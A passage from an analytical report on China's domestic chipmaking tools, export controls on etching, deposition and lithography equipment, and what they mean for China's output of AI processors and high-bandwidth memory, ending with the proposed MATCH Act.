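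Foreign lithography also makes YMTC's target for its fourth plant harder to meet than it looks. If foreign lithography and inspection tools took 25% of the equipment budget, YMTC would have to buy about 93% of its other equipment, by value, from Chinese suppliers to reach a 70% Chinese share.

### The unpublished 50% rule

Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025) cites three people familiar with the matter, who said that chipmakers seeking state approval to build or expand a plant had to prove through their procurement tenders that at least half the equipment would be Chinese. They said officials usually rejected applications that fell short but made allowances for tools in short supply.

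No public document contains the rule, and China's industry ministry did not respond to Reuters. 임 later described it as an informal recommendation. That is a weaker claim, and it may rest on the same reporting. YMTC's third plant fits the rule, but YMTC had its own reasons to buy Chinese tools. The rule probably exists in some form, but it is uncertain how strictly officials apply it.

A quota for Chinese tools makes purchases a less reliable guide to the tools' quality. If a factory freely chooses a Chinese etcher, its engineers probably think it is worth the money, but under a quota they may buy it to get the plant approved and use it for an easy step. Reuters found that chipmakers were choosing Chinese suppliers even for tools they could still buy from the United States, Japan, South Korea or Europe.

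The exemption is better evidence of the tools' quality. Reuters' sources said officials relaxed the requirement for advanced production lines because Chinese equipment was not yet fully available for them. If so, the Chinese government did not think in late 2025 that its toolmakers could equip such a line.

The quota could still improve the tools by giving their makers wafers to learn on. One of Reuters' sources said the quota had accelerated Naura's progress in etching. American controls had a similar effect earlier. A former Naura employee recalled that SMIC and other chipmakers gave Chinese suppliers little chance until the 2023 restrictions left the chipmakers no choice.

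Public procurement records give reason to doubt the most optimistic accounts. State-affiliated bodies placed a record 421 orders for Chinese lithography machines and parts in 2025, worth about 850 million yuan in total, or an average of about 2 million yuan ($280,000) each. ASML's machines sold for an average of $42 million each in 2024, so the 421 orders together were worth about as much as three ASML machines. Most of the orders must have been for parts or for small, simple machines.

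### SMIC and CXMT

SMIC's factories use Chinese tools most heavily on easier steps and older chips. TrendForce, citing the Chinese press, reported that Naura made more than 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces on SMIC's 28 nm lines. Furnaces treat many wafers at once and don't cut fine patterns, so success with them is weak evidence of how well Chinese etchers perform.

The evidence for etching comes from two anonymous sources, who told Reuters in December 2025 that Naura was testing etchers on SMIC's 7 nm line, after SMIC had successfully put others into use at 14 nm. SMIC was already making 7 nm chips for Huawei in 2023, so it must have started with etchers from other suppliers. AMEC may have been one of them, but most of SMIC's advanced equipment was probably foreign.

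SMIC has also continued to buy American tools legally. In 2025, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party collected licence records from toolmakers. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one company applied for 196 licences to sell to SMIC or its restricted affiliates. BIS approved 110 and denied 22, with the rest pending or returned without a decision. It approved 39 of another company's 66 applications and denied 5. The committee thought these sales were very likely for older generations of chip. SMIC's factories for those chips could often buy American machines, which reduced the pressure to replace them with Chinese ones.

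The public record on the DRAM maker CXMT contains more about its foreign suppliers than its Chinese ones. The committee found that between 2022 and 2024, CXMT was among the 30 largest Chinese customers of four of the world's five biggest toolmakers, and a sister company in Beijing was among the 30 largest for all five. CXMT was not on the Entity List, so its plants for older chips had easier access to American tools than YMTC did.

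AMEC's reported progress in DRAM gives some indirect evidence. A Chinese brokerage described one of AMEC's etchers as in volume use for DRAM masks, and CXMT is the most likely large customer. Jiemian News' *China memory chipmakers expand capacity as prices rebound, supply tightens* reported that AMEC's tungsten tool for filling contact holes had passed a mass-production trial and won volume orders. The report did not name the buyer or say whether it made DRAM or NAND.

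### Whether Chinese toolmakers can build enough machines

AMEC had shipped more than 6,800 etching chambers by the end of 2025, according to Jiemian News. A memory plant needs far fewer for its deepest holes. A chip with 300 layers of 50 nm each has 15 µm to etch through in total. At about 0.3 µm per minute, the speed Tokyo Electron described for its low-temperature process, this takes 50 minutes per wafer. A plant making 50,000 wafers a month would need about 64 chambers with 90% uptime, or about 130 at half that speed.

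A real plant would need more chambers, because NAND also has deep trenches and contacts, and machines spend time moving wafers. But even several hundred chambers would be a small fraction of the number AMEC has already built. If its deep-hole etchers work well enough, AMEC could probably make enough of them for a plant the size of YMTC's third.

Supplying the whole country is a much larger task. Naura and AMEC, China's two biggest toolmakers, had revenue of 16 billion yuan and 5 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, according to Reuters. Together, that is about $5.8 billion at an annual rate, at 7.2 yuan to the dollar. Chinese factories spent $38 billion, more than six times as much, with the five largest foreign toolmakers in those companies' 2024 financial years, by the committee's count.

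China has many smaller toolmakers, but they compete for the same customers. Yicai Global's *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say* (2026) quoted an industry association's secretary-general as saying that some types of equipment had more than 20 Chinese developers with similar products. Price wars leave each company less money for research. Production trials are also scarce, and if ten companies share them, each gets less of the testing on production lines that it needs to improve its machines. Mergers could help, and Naura and AMEC both bought control of smaller toolmakers in 2026.

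Estimates of Chinese toolmakers' share of China's tool market vary widely. The House Select Committee on the CCP cited 6% for 2020 and 14% for 2023. The Soochow Securities analysts put the share at 13% as early as 2017, so the two series must define the market differently. TrendForce relayed a Chinese report that put the overall share above 30% and the share in etching and deposition above 40%. All of these sources agree that the share is rising, but their figures can't be combined into one trend.

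### What China's imports reveal

The five foreign toolmakers are Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron and ASML. China's spending with them rose by 66% between 2022 and 2024, to 39% of their worldwide revenue. The committee concluded that China would buy the equipment elsewhere or build it if it could, but couldn't yet do either.

That conclusion is too broad for etching and deposition, because the $38 billion total includes lithography and inspection tools, for which Chinese factories have few domestic alternatives. ASML's system sales were 21.8 billion euros in 2024, and 36% of its revenue came from China. That suggests it sold roughly $9 billion of machines there, almost a quarter of the total, and those sales are unrelated to the quality of AMEC's etchers.

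Lam's sales are a better comparison because Lam competes directly with AMEC and Naura. The committee reported that Chinese companies under restrictions by February 2025 accounted for $3.7 billion of Lam's revenue in 2024, or 59% of its revenue from China. Lam's revenue from China was therefore about $6.3 billion that year. The same calculation gives about $4.4 billion for 2023.

AMEC's mainland sales in 2025, after another year of growth, were only about $1.7 billion. Lam's figure includes spare parts and service, but the gap is large enough to show that Chinese factories still wanted many American machines in 2024. The sales figures don't show whether this was because Lam's tools gave better yields, because Chinese toolmakers couldn't deliver enough machines, or because the factories expected tighter controls and were stockpiling.

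A fall in American sales does not by itself show that Chinese tools have improved. Between 2022 and 2024, the three American toolmakers' sales to Chinese companies that were under restrictions at the time fell by 56%, to $786 million, while such sales by ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled. Tokyo Electron alone sold these companies $1.23 billion of equipment in 2024. Some factories that lost access to Lam may have bought a Japanese etcher instead of a Chinese one.

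The committee's data stop in early 2025, before Reuters reported the 50% rule and before YMTC equipped its third plant. They are good evidence that China depended heavily on foreign tools in 2024, but they can't show how much of that dependence remained two years later.

### Foreign parts inside Chinese tools

A Chinese etcher may depend on imported parts. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other companies. Some of an etcher's most important parts are also named in the export limits: pulsed radio-frequency power supplies, fast gas valves and wafer chucks with many heating zones. American companies such as Advanced Energy and MKS are major suppliers of the power equipment, and Japanese companies are strong in valves and chucks.

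BIS controls some of these parts through section 744.23(a)(4) of its regulations, which requires a licence when an American company knows that a listed item is for making certain chipmaking tools in China. The rule depends on what the Chinese company is making, so it can apply to a part that would need no licence if shipped to an ordinary factory.

The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced this kind of control in October 2022. It said it was keeping the control because Chinese equipment would weaken its other restrictions, so it was openly trying to slow Chinese toolmaking.

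Companies warned BIS that its controls would encourage foreign firms to stop using American products in their designs. BIS replied that it had focused the rules and tried to reduce that incentive. The incentive is unusually strong for a Chinese toolmaker, because losing one valve supplier could stop it from shipping a machine worth millions of dollars. Valves and power supplies are also easier to stockpile or buy through an intermediary than a complete etcher.

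The parts control could also change which limits a Chinese machine passes. If AMEC's etcher met the 300-millisecond limit only because of an imported valve, and AMEC had to replace it with a Chinese valve that took 400 milliseconds, the machine would no longer pass 3B001.c.1.c. It might still etch nearly as well on steps that don't need rapid gas changes.

Evidence of Chinese replacements is patchy. In the most relevant case, sources told Reuters that Naura had developed electrostatic chucks to replace worn ones in Lam machines that Lam could no longer service. If that is right, Naura can make one of the parts the export limits name well enough to work inside an American tool. Reuters did not report how many heating zones the chucks had, how long they lasted or how they affected yield.

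Naura's Entity List designation may have slowed the company, but it clearly did not stop production. In the first half of 2026, more than a year after the designation, Naura's revenue was about 25% higher than a year earlier. Revenue at AMEC, which BIS had not listed, grew by about a third over the same period. Naura could have used Chinese parts, Japanese parts or American parts it had in stock, and some of its growth may have come from buying other companies.

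Chinese suppliers are also moving into simpler products. Jiemian News reported that local makers of wafer carriers, the boxes that hold wafers between steps, expected to win more than half the orders from some customers in 2026. Carriers must be extremely clean, but they are far easier to make than pulsed power supplies. DIGITIMES's *YMTC builds China chip supply chain around Wuhan fabs* (2026) reported that 17 companies had signed projects worth more than 6 billion yuan around YMTC's plants. These are investment plans for equipment, materials and components, and it is too early to tell which will produce parts that toolmakers can use.

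Some Chinese workshops already make parts for foreign toolmakers, which is why BIS created a temporary licence for that trade. These workshops have experience with demanding customers, though the foreign companies may buy their most difficult parts elsewhere. For AMEC's deep-hole etcher, neither the share of imported parts nor the size of its stockpile is public. AMEC has the factory space to build hundreds of chambers, but it is unknown how many it could finish without American and Japanese parts.

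## What the tools mean for China's supply of AI chips

In late 2026, the scarcest part of a Chinese AI processor is its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese factories can probably make enough of the logic chips that do the computing, though they print them with imported lithography machines. American limits on etching and deposition tools therefore matter most for memory plants. Output in 2026 depends little on whether Chinese tools pass those limits, because CXMT, the main Chinese company trying to make HBM, already owns many foreign tools.

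### From wafer to processor

Huawei has the largest share of China's AI chip market of any Chinese designer, according to Epoch AI, a research group. Its main product in 2026, the Ascend 950, has two logic dies, which are pieces cut from a finished wafer. SMIC makes most of these dies. The 950DT version also has four stacks of HBM, which a packaging plant mounts next to the logic dies on a base that wires them together.

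Every stage loses some parts, and the scarcest part limits the number of finished processors. If SMIC makes logic dies for 2 million processors but Huawei can get HBM for only 500,000, Huawei has to store the remaining dies or pair them with slower memory.

Production is also slow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC and its partners take about eight months to turn a blank wafer into packaged Ascends, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. At that pace, an etcher that starts running at SMIC in June adds nothing to that year's supply.

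### The lithography limits

BIS controls lithography machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm. This covers extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which work at 13.5 nm. For longer wavelengths, BIS first calculates the smallest feature a machine can print:

smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens focuses on the wafer. A machine meets this condition if the result is 45 nm or less.

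An immersion machine has water between the lens and the wafer, which allows an aperture of 1.35. At 193 nm, the formula gives 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nm, which is below the limit. A dry machine with an aperture of 0.93 gets about 52 nm, which is above it. No dry lens can have an aperture above 1, so even a perfect one would reach only 48 nm, still above the limit. At this wavelength, the limit therefore puts immersion machines under export control but not dry ones.

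The factor of 0.25, the theoretical minimum for printing regular lines in one exposure, matters as much as the 45 nm limit. The Wassenaar version of the limit uses 0.35, which gives the same immersion machine a calculated resolution of 50 nm and leaves it uncontrolled.

The second condition is the alignment error between layers. An immersion machine falls in the stricter tier if its error is at most 1.5 nm, and in the looser tier if its error is above 1.5 nm but no more than 2.4 nm. Alignment matters because SMIC makes its 7 nm chips by patterning the same layer several times, and a small shift between exposures can ruin a line in the pattern.

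### Chinese lithography machines in late 2026

China began producing its own immersion machines in 2026. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters story, identified the maker as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology, a state-owned company with no website. It has absorbed teams from two older lithography firms, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) and Yuliangsheng. It planned to build about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC and CXMT.

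A day later, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered the first five machines and that factories were starting to test them. Reuters' source expected the machine to need more testing and said it was far from matching ASML's. JP Morgan's analysts similarly said that a handful of machines does not prove the yield, alignment, speed and reliability needed for volume production.

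Aishengna's machine almost certainly meets the 45 nm condition, since any 193 nm machine with a numerical aperture above about 1.07 does. Its alignment error is not public, so it is unclear which tier, if either, would cover it.

SMEE also exhibited new machines in November. According to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026), the company claims that more than 90% of the key components in its wafer lithography systems are Chinese and that the systems are moving into volume production. The 90% figure covers only where the parts come from, and a machine made entirely of Chinese parts could still be a dry lithography system for older chips.

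These deliveries came earlier than some forecasters expected. In June 2026, the AI Futures Project had put commercial-scale Chinese immersion lithography in the mid-2030s, as ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) noted a month later. Five machines under test are not commercial scale, so they don't refute that forecast. If Aishengna delivers 20 working machines in 2027, the forecast date will look much too late.

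China is further from producing its own EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had built a prototype. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, noted that it would reportedly not be commercially viable before 2030, and argued that China's access to older foreign machines was the more pressing problem.

### How many logic chips the machines can print

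*The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, American Enterprise Institute, April 2026) estimates how many chips those older machines could print. It starts from the 129 immersion machines of the relevant type that ASML shipped in 2024. Chinese buyers accounted for about 70% of sales, so they probably acquired close to 90.

Each machine can expose at least 275 wafers an hour, or about 2.4 million a year if it runs nonstop. A 7 nm chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and about a dozen of them need two to four exposures on an immersion machine. Fedasiuk and Torres concluded that the 90 machines could support several million 7 nm wafers.

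That figure is an upper limit. If 12 of 80 steps need four exposures each and the rest need one, a wafer needs 116 exposures, and 90 machines running without a break could finish about 1.9 million wafers a year. Dry machines can handle many of the easier steps, which raises output, while maintenance and idle time lower it. Many of the 90 machines also went to factories that make memory or older chips.

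Even a small part of that capacity would be enough for Huawei. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimated in 2025 that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It also estimated that making millions of Ascend dies would take no more than 20,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis gave the number of dies as "per month" too, but probably meant per year, because 20,000 wafers hold only about 1.6 million dies of the size Huawei used in 2025, before any losses.

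Yield is the share of those dies that work. If defects land at random, it falls exponentially as dies get larger. Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip. At the same defect density, yield would be about 18% for a 665 mm² die, the size used in Huawei's older Ascend 910C, and about 35% for a 400 mm² die, the size used in the 950.

A wafer holds roughly 80 of the larger dies used in the 910C, of which about 14 would be good, enough for seven processors. It holds roughly 143 of the smaller dies used in the 950, of which about 50 would be good, enough for 25 processors. This higher output is probably why Huawei made the dies smaller, although each does less work than a large one would on the same process.

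Actual yields may be worse. TechRadar's *This Chinese chip giant is boosting production*, citing Bloomberg, put the yield of the main AI chips from Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, at 20%. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) cites the same figure as the low end for SMIC's 5 nm process. At 20%, a million Ascend 950s would use about 70,000 wafers, a tenth of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity for 2026. Phone chips and other products also need that capacity, but logic production would become the tightest limit on AI chip output only if they used nearly all of the rest.

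Fedasiuk and Torres call logic the most consequential of China's three bottlenecks, ahead of memory and packaging, and the hardest to replicate. That view is reasonable for the long run, because without EUV, SMIC will struggle to fit as many transistors on a die as TSMC does. It is less convincing for 2026, because their calculation covers only lithography, not whether Huawei can get memory for the dies.

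They recommend a presumption of denial for all advanced lithography exports to China and an end to foreign servicing of the machines already there. They present both measures as complementing the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress. They also want BIS to control machines by measured performance instead of the buyer's declared use. Existing limits on feature size and alignment do this in part. The gap is mostly in the looser tier, where a machine that meets both conditions can still go to some Chinese buyers without an American licence.

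### Estimates of output in 2026

Published figures for 2026 differ partly because some count dies and others count finished processors. An Ascend 910C or 950 has two logic dies, so 1.6 million dies make at most 800,000 processors.

| Source | Figure for 2026 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million Ascend processors | Huawei uses Chinese, stockpiled and smuggled memory |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 Ascend processors | CXMT and a smaller firm, XMC, increase production quickly |
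| Fedasiuk and Torres | 1.6 million Ascend logic dies | Immersion machines are the only limit |
| Bloomberg, on Huawei | 600,000 Ascend 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies for the whole range | Huawei meets its 2025 plan |
| Bloomberg, on Cambricon | 500,000 processors | Cambricon more than triples its output |

The Bloomberg figures for Huawei come from the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Fedasiuk and Torres's figure of 1.6 million dies is also Huawei's target. They judged that China's machines would almost certainly be able to print that many, which is a weaker claim than forecasting that Huawei will sell them.

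Epoch AI has the most detailed model, which builds its total of 1.5 million processors from the memory available to Huawei. Half are 950PRs, which probably use a slower, cheaper type of memory. Another 430,000 are older 910Cs with HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or obtained through smugglers in 2025. The remaining 320,000 are 950DTs, of which 240,000 use Chinese HBM and 80,000 use HBM smuggled in 2026.

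The total falls to 990,000 without the stockpiled and smuggled memory, and to 750,000, all of them 950PRs, without Chinese HBM as well. Epoch infers the smuggled amounts from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls that part of the estimate highly speculative.

Huawei's processors are also slower on average than Nvidia's H100, a processor from 2022. Epoch uses the H100's advertised speed as its unit of computing power. By that measure, Huawei's 1.5 million processors equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch expects from Nvidia. The 240,000 processors with Chinese HBM equal about 120,000 H100s.

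Output in earlier years is a poor guide to what Chinese factories can do. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million Ascend dies made by TSMC. Much of Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025 therefore did not depend on SMIC's yield or tools.

### What stacked memory asks of etching and deposition

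To make HBM, a factory first needs good DRAM dies, which have deep, evenly coated capacitor holes. It then etches through-silicon vias to connect eight or more dies in a stack. BIS restricted tools for this etching step in December 2024.

A deposition tool lines each via with an insulator to keep current from leaking into the silicon, and a second tool adds a barrier and a thin layer of copper. These films have to be continuous even at the bottom of a hole ten times as deep as it is wide. The factory has to deposit them at moderate temperatures because the transistors on the die are already finished. A plating machine then fills the via with copper. Any void in the copper can raise the resistance or crack the connection when the chip heats up.

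A stack of eight dies with 3,000 vias each has 24,000 connections. Without spares, a failure rate of one in a million connections ruins about 2% of stacks, and a rate of one in 100,000 ruins about 21%. Designers include spare vias to reduce these losses, but spares can't compensate for an etcher that etches a whole area of the wafer too shallowly.

Joining the dies causes further losses. If 60% of the DRAM dies are good and each of eight joins succeeds 90% of the time, about 26% of the original dies end up in a working stack.

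CXMT is near that level. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cited two people who put CXMT's yield at 20% to 30% for HBM3E, which accounted for most HBM revenue worldwide in the second quarter of 2026. SK Hynix, the market leader, achieves around 70%. One of the sources expected CXMT to begin limited production by the end of the year. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* had reported that CXMT was already making small quantities. The two accounts are consistent if those small quantities were the samples that CXMT sent to chip designers.

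One source also told Reuters that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3. That casts doubt on Epoch's figure of 240,000 processors with Chinese HBM. The 950DT needs 4 terabytes per second from four stacks, or 1 from each, but a standard HBM3 stack supplies about 0.8. If CXMT's stacks run at that speed and production starts only at the end of the year, few finished 950DTs will contain them in 2026.

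The shortage is already affecting prices. Chinese chipmakers pay several times the normal price for HBM from unofficial channels, according to Reuters' sources. Reuters reported in September that Huawei, Cambricon and two other designers had raised their prices by 20% to 50%.

CXMT has bought heavily from foreign toolmakers and much of its equipment is probably still foreign, so its low yield is weak evidence about Chinese tools. Inexperience with stacking could explain much of the yield gap with SK Hynix, which has made HBM for more than a decade. American controls may have contributed too, since they limit CXMT's access to some of the most advanced tools.

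CXMT is much stronger in ordinary DRAM. *CXMT surging forward in memory race* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, reported that CXMT had supplied LPDDR6, the newest low-power memory, for a flagship smartphone that was among the first to use it. This gives Huawei a fallback. The 950PR probably uses memory similar to LPDDR. Its memory moves 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. The 950PR is good at processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation for each byte read from memory, but slower at generating the answer.

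### Why memory uses more wafers than logic

Memory is scarce partly because each processor needs many more memory dies than logic dies. A 950DT with 96 GB of HBM has two logic dies and four stacks of eight DRAM dies, or 32 DRAM dies in all. An HBM die measures roughly 120 mm², so about 500 fit on a wafer. The table shows how many wafers a million such processors need, ignoring packaging losses and the control die at the bottom of each stack. It assumes CXMT's reported yield covers every step from the DRAM wafer to the finished stack.

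| Part | Yield | Wafers for a million processors |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 20% | 70,000 |
| Logic | 35% | 40,000 |
| HBM | 25%, about CXMT's level | 256,000 |
| HBM | 70%, about SK Hynix's level | 91,000 |

Memory uses more wafers than logic, even with good yields for memory and poor ones for logic. China also has less capacity for HBM than for advanced logic. According to Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, up from 5,000 at the start of the year. That would be half of what SemiAnalysis estimates for SMIC's advanced logic.

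### Chinese tools for stacking and packaging

Epoch lists the tools for stacking chips and notes whether export controls cover them. It made the list for a future Huawei technique that stacks logic dies, but most of the steps are the same for HBM. The last column adds Chinese machines.

| Step | Main foreign suppliers | Export-controlled, according to Epoch AI | Chinese machines |
|---|---|---|---|
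| Etching vias | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam yes, Tokyo Electron no | AMEC, with repeat orders |
| Lining and filling vias | Applied Materials, Lam, Tokyo Electron | Yes | ACM Research, plating tools in volume use |
| Thinning wafers | DISCO, Tokyo Seimitsu | Limited restrictions | Hwatsing, polishing and thinning tools |
| Cutting wafers into dies | DISCO, Panasonic | No | AMEC, plasma dicing |
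| Bonding dies with copper pads | Besi, Applied Materials | No | Naura, unveiled in March 2026 |

If Epoch is right about Tokyo Electron, CXMT can buy a Japanese via etcher whether or not AMEC's machine passes the American limit. As long as it can, the quality of AMEC's via etcher matters more for CXMT's costs and security of supply than for the number of stacks CXMT can make.

The South Korean newspaper ETNews reported on 4 September 2026 that Chinese toolmakers were moving into packaging. AsiaAI.FYI's *China's Advanced Packaging Push* (2026), an English summary drafted with AI, lists Naura's hybrid bonding tools, AMEC's plasma dicing machines and Hwatsing's polishing equipment, and says much of the new equipment is still in early validation. The summary misidentifies ETNews as Chinese media. It also presents the packaging effort as a way around American controls on wafer-processing tools,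 which is an overstatement because chipmakers still need good DRAM and logic dies even with better packaging.

Naura's bonder may also do little for HBM in the near term. Hybrid bonding joins copper pads directly, whereas HBM makers have so far mostly used tiny solder bumps. Huawei needs hybrid bonding to stack logic dies, but Epoch doesn't expect an Ascend with stacked logic before 2030.

The final assembly of processor and memory into one package is probably a smaller obstacle. China has large packaging companies, including JCET and Tongfu, with decades of experience. Poor assembly still wastes scarce memory, because the working HBM in a failed package is usually lost. Epoch assumed that 80% of Huawei's earlier packages worked. Raising that share to 95% would give Huawei about 19% more processors from the same memory.

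### If Chinese etching and deposition tools are good enough, and if they are not

While CXMT and SMIC can still buy foreign tools, good Chinese machines mainly save money and have little effect on output. They would have a large effect on output if the United States and its allies stopped selling etching and deposition tools to China altogether.

If Chinese tools can handle every etching and deposition step in a memory plant, CXMT could keep expanding and reach 100,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2028, as SemiAnalysis expects. If the tools fail on the hardest steps, such as capacitor holes and vias, CXMT stays at about 30,000 a month.

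The table shows a full year of production at each level for all Chinese buyers, measured in 950DTs with 96 GB. Each 950DT equals about half an H100.

| Case | HBM wafers a month | HBM yield | Processors a year | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools not good enough | 30,000 | 25% | 1.4 million | 0.7 million |
| Tools not good enough | 30,000 | 70% | 3.9 million | 2.0 million |
| Tools good enough | 100,000 | 25% | 4.7 million | 2.3 million |
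| Tools good enough | 100,000 | 70% | 13.1 million | 6.6 million |

These figures are upper limits for comparing the cases, not forecasts. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce only about 1 million H100-equivalents using Chinese HBM in 2028. That estimate covers only Huawei's share and allows for the gradual build-up of capacity and a five-month delay between starting a memory wafer and finishing a processor. Huawei also plans to put more memory in its later chips.

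CXMT could increase its output of working chips almost as much by raising its yield from 25% to 70% as by more than tripling its capacity. It can work on yield with the foreign tools it already has, so a ban on new tools would not stop that improvement. A ban on parts and servicing would do more damage, because worn chambers lower yield before they fail.

The second case may also underestimate capacity. SemiAnalysis's figures imply that CXMT will run about 350,000 DRAM wafers a month at the end of 2026, with less than 9% of them for HBM. If CXMT raised that share to 20% without building new DRAM lines, it would have about 70,000 wafers a month for HBM. It would need more tools for vias and stacking, but not for capacitors. It would also have to make less memory for phones and computers, at a time when that memory sells for high prices.

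Good etching and deposition tools would not be enough for the first case either. SemiAnalysis projects that CXMT's total DRAM capacity will grow to about 500,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028, and the new lines would also need lithography machines. If the ban covered lithography machines too, CXMT would have to share the 20 a year that Aishengna plans to make with SMIC and others.

At 13.1 million processors a year, logic capacity would start to matter again. SMIC would need about 520,000 wafers a year at a yield of 35%, more than half the capacity SemiAnalysis expects it to have in 2027. At a yield of 20%, it would need about 920,000, nearly all of that capacity.

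Epoch expects Nvidia to produce nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 15 times as many as in the most favourable case for China, the bottom row of the table. For 2030, Epoch tested an optimistic scenario in which China runs 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of Nvidia's expected output for 2028.

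## 2026: proposals to widen, move or drop the limits

The proposed Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would make BIS's stricter tier, entry 3B001, a legal minimum for five years. It would also put every immersion lithography machine under country-wide control and press Japan and the Netherlands to match American restrictions. On 9 December, The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House had included the bill in its final version of the annual defence bill, and that the US Congress was on track to pass it within days.

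For most etching and deposition tools outside 3B001, the bill would have officials judge whether China already makes comparable machines in volume, and public evidence is rarely enough to tell.

### Dutch and Japanese controls since 2023

The United States, Japan and the Netherlands each run their own controls, as TrendForce (2026) notes. Japan's list took effect in July 2023 and covers 23 kinds of equipment, including 11 for deposition and three for etching. Several of the limits BIS issued that October closely resemble Japan's.

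The Dutch list is shorter. Since September 2023, it has covered immersion machines with an alignment error of 1.5 nm or less and a few deposition tools, including some that deposit the metal in a transistor's gate. The Netherlands added two older models of immersion machine in 2024 and some measuring and inspection tools in 2025. The Dutch government can still license sales of the listed tools. *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (Van Gerven, 2026) describes ASML's exports of immersion machines as only partly restricted.

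Japan and the Netherlands differ most from the United States in how they treat buyers. An American firm needs a licence to sell SMIC or YMTC almost anything, while the Japanese and Dutch controls mostly apply to listed tools. Tokyo Electron can therefore sell an ordinary etcher to a factory that Lam cannot supply.

The lists of tools differ too, so CXMT may be free to buy a Japanese through-silicon-via etcher. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls the bill's restriction on servicing existing equipment critical, because Dutch and Japanese engineers can still work in Chinese plants that American engineers have to avoid.

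### The tools the bill names

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman from Washington State, introduced the bill on 2 April 2026. In that version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), four types of equipment were covered "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", overlay being the alignment between layers:

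- deep-ultraviolet immersion lithography machines;
- deposition and etching tools for through-silicon vias;
- cryogenic (low-temperature) etchers;
- cobalt deposition equipment.

Controlling tools by type avoids several weaknesses of thresholds. A toolmaker could not avoid the controls by fitting 19 heating zones instead of 20, and nobody would have to agree on how to calculate a 2% variation in etch depth.

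However, controlling tools by type also covers crude machines. The bill would have restored the controls that BIS lifted in 2023 on older cobalt tools. It also left "cryogenic" undefined, so companies could have disputed how cold an etcher has to run to count as cryogenic. AMEC already reports a low-temperature etcher in volume production.

Baumgartner offered a replacement within three weeks. This text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), drops the via, low-temperature and cobalt categories. The substitute still contains a new country-wide restriction on ASML's immersion machines, according to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*.

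The replacement keeps that restriction by using the lithography paragraph of 3B993 without its condition on alignment error. The paragraph's 45 nm limit on feature size remains. Almost any immersion machine meets that limit, but dry machines do not.

In June, Baumgartner offered a third version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the defence bill. Its minimum list contains 3B001, 3B002 (chip-testing equipment) and the shortened lithography paragraph. The table compares how each set of rules treats five machines. "Officials decide" means that country-wide control would depend on whether China makes a comparable tool in volume. Rules for particular buyers would still apply.

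| Machine | BIS rules, August 2026 | MATCH Act, as introduced | MATCH Act, June version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion machine with an alignment error of 2 nm | Depends on the buyer | Denied to all of China | Presumed denied to all of China |
| Via etcher that passes 3B001.c.4 | Licence for any buyer; case-by-case review unless a stricter rule applies | Denied to all of China | Presumed denied to all of China |
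| Via etcher too slow to pass c.4 | Depends on the buyer | Denied to all of China | Officials decide |
| Deep-hole etcher in 3B993 | Depends on the buyer | Denied to all of China unless officials exempt it | Officials decide |
| Low-temperature etcher outside 3B001 and 3B993 | Depends on the buyer | Denied to all of China | Officials decide |

Each version exempts plants in China that foreign companies already own. Samsung and SK Hynix could therefore keep equipping their existing Chinese factories, which weakens one of their reported reasons for testing AMEC's etchers.

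The June version would affect etching mainly through Japan. If Tokyo Electron's via etchers meet the c.4 parameters, Japan would have to restrict them or Washington would try to restrict them itself. CXMT would then depend much more on AMEC's via etcher, whose speed and depth variation are unknown.

### A foreign-availability test that mostly adds tools

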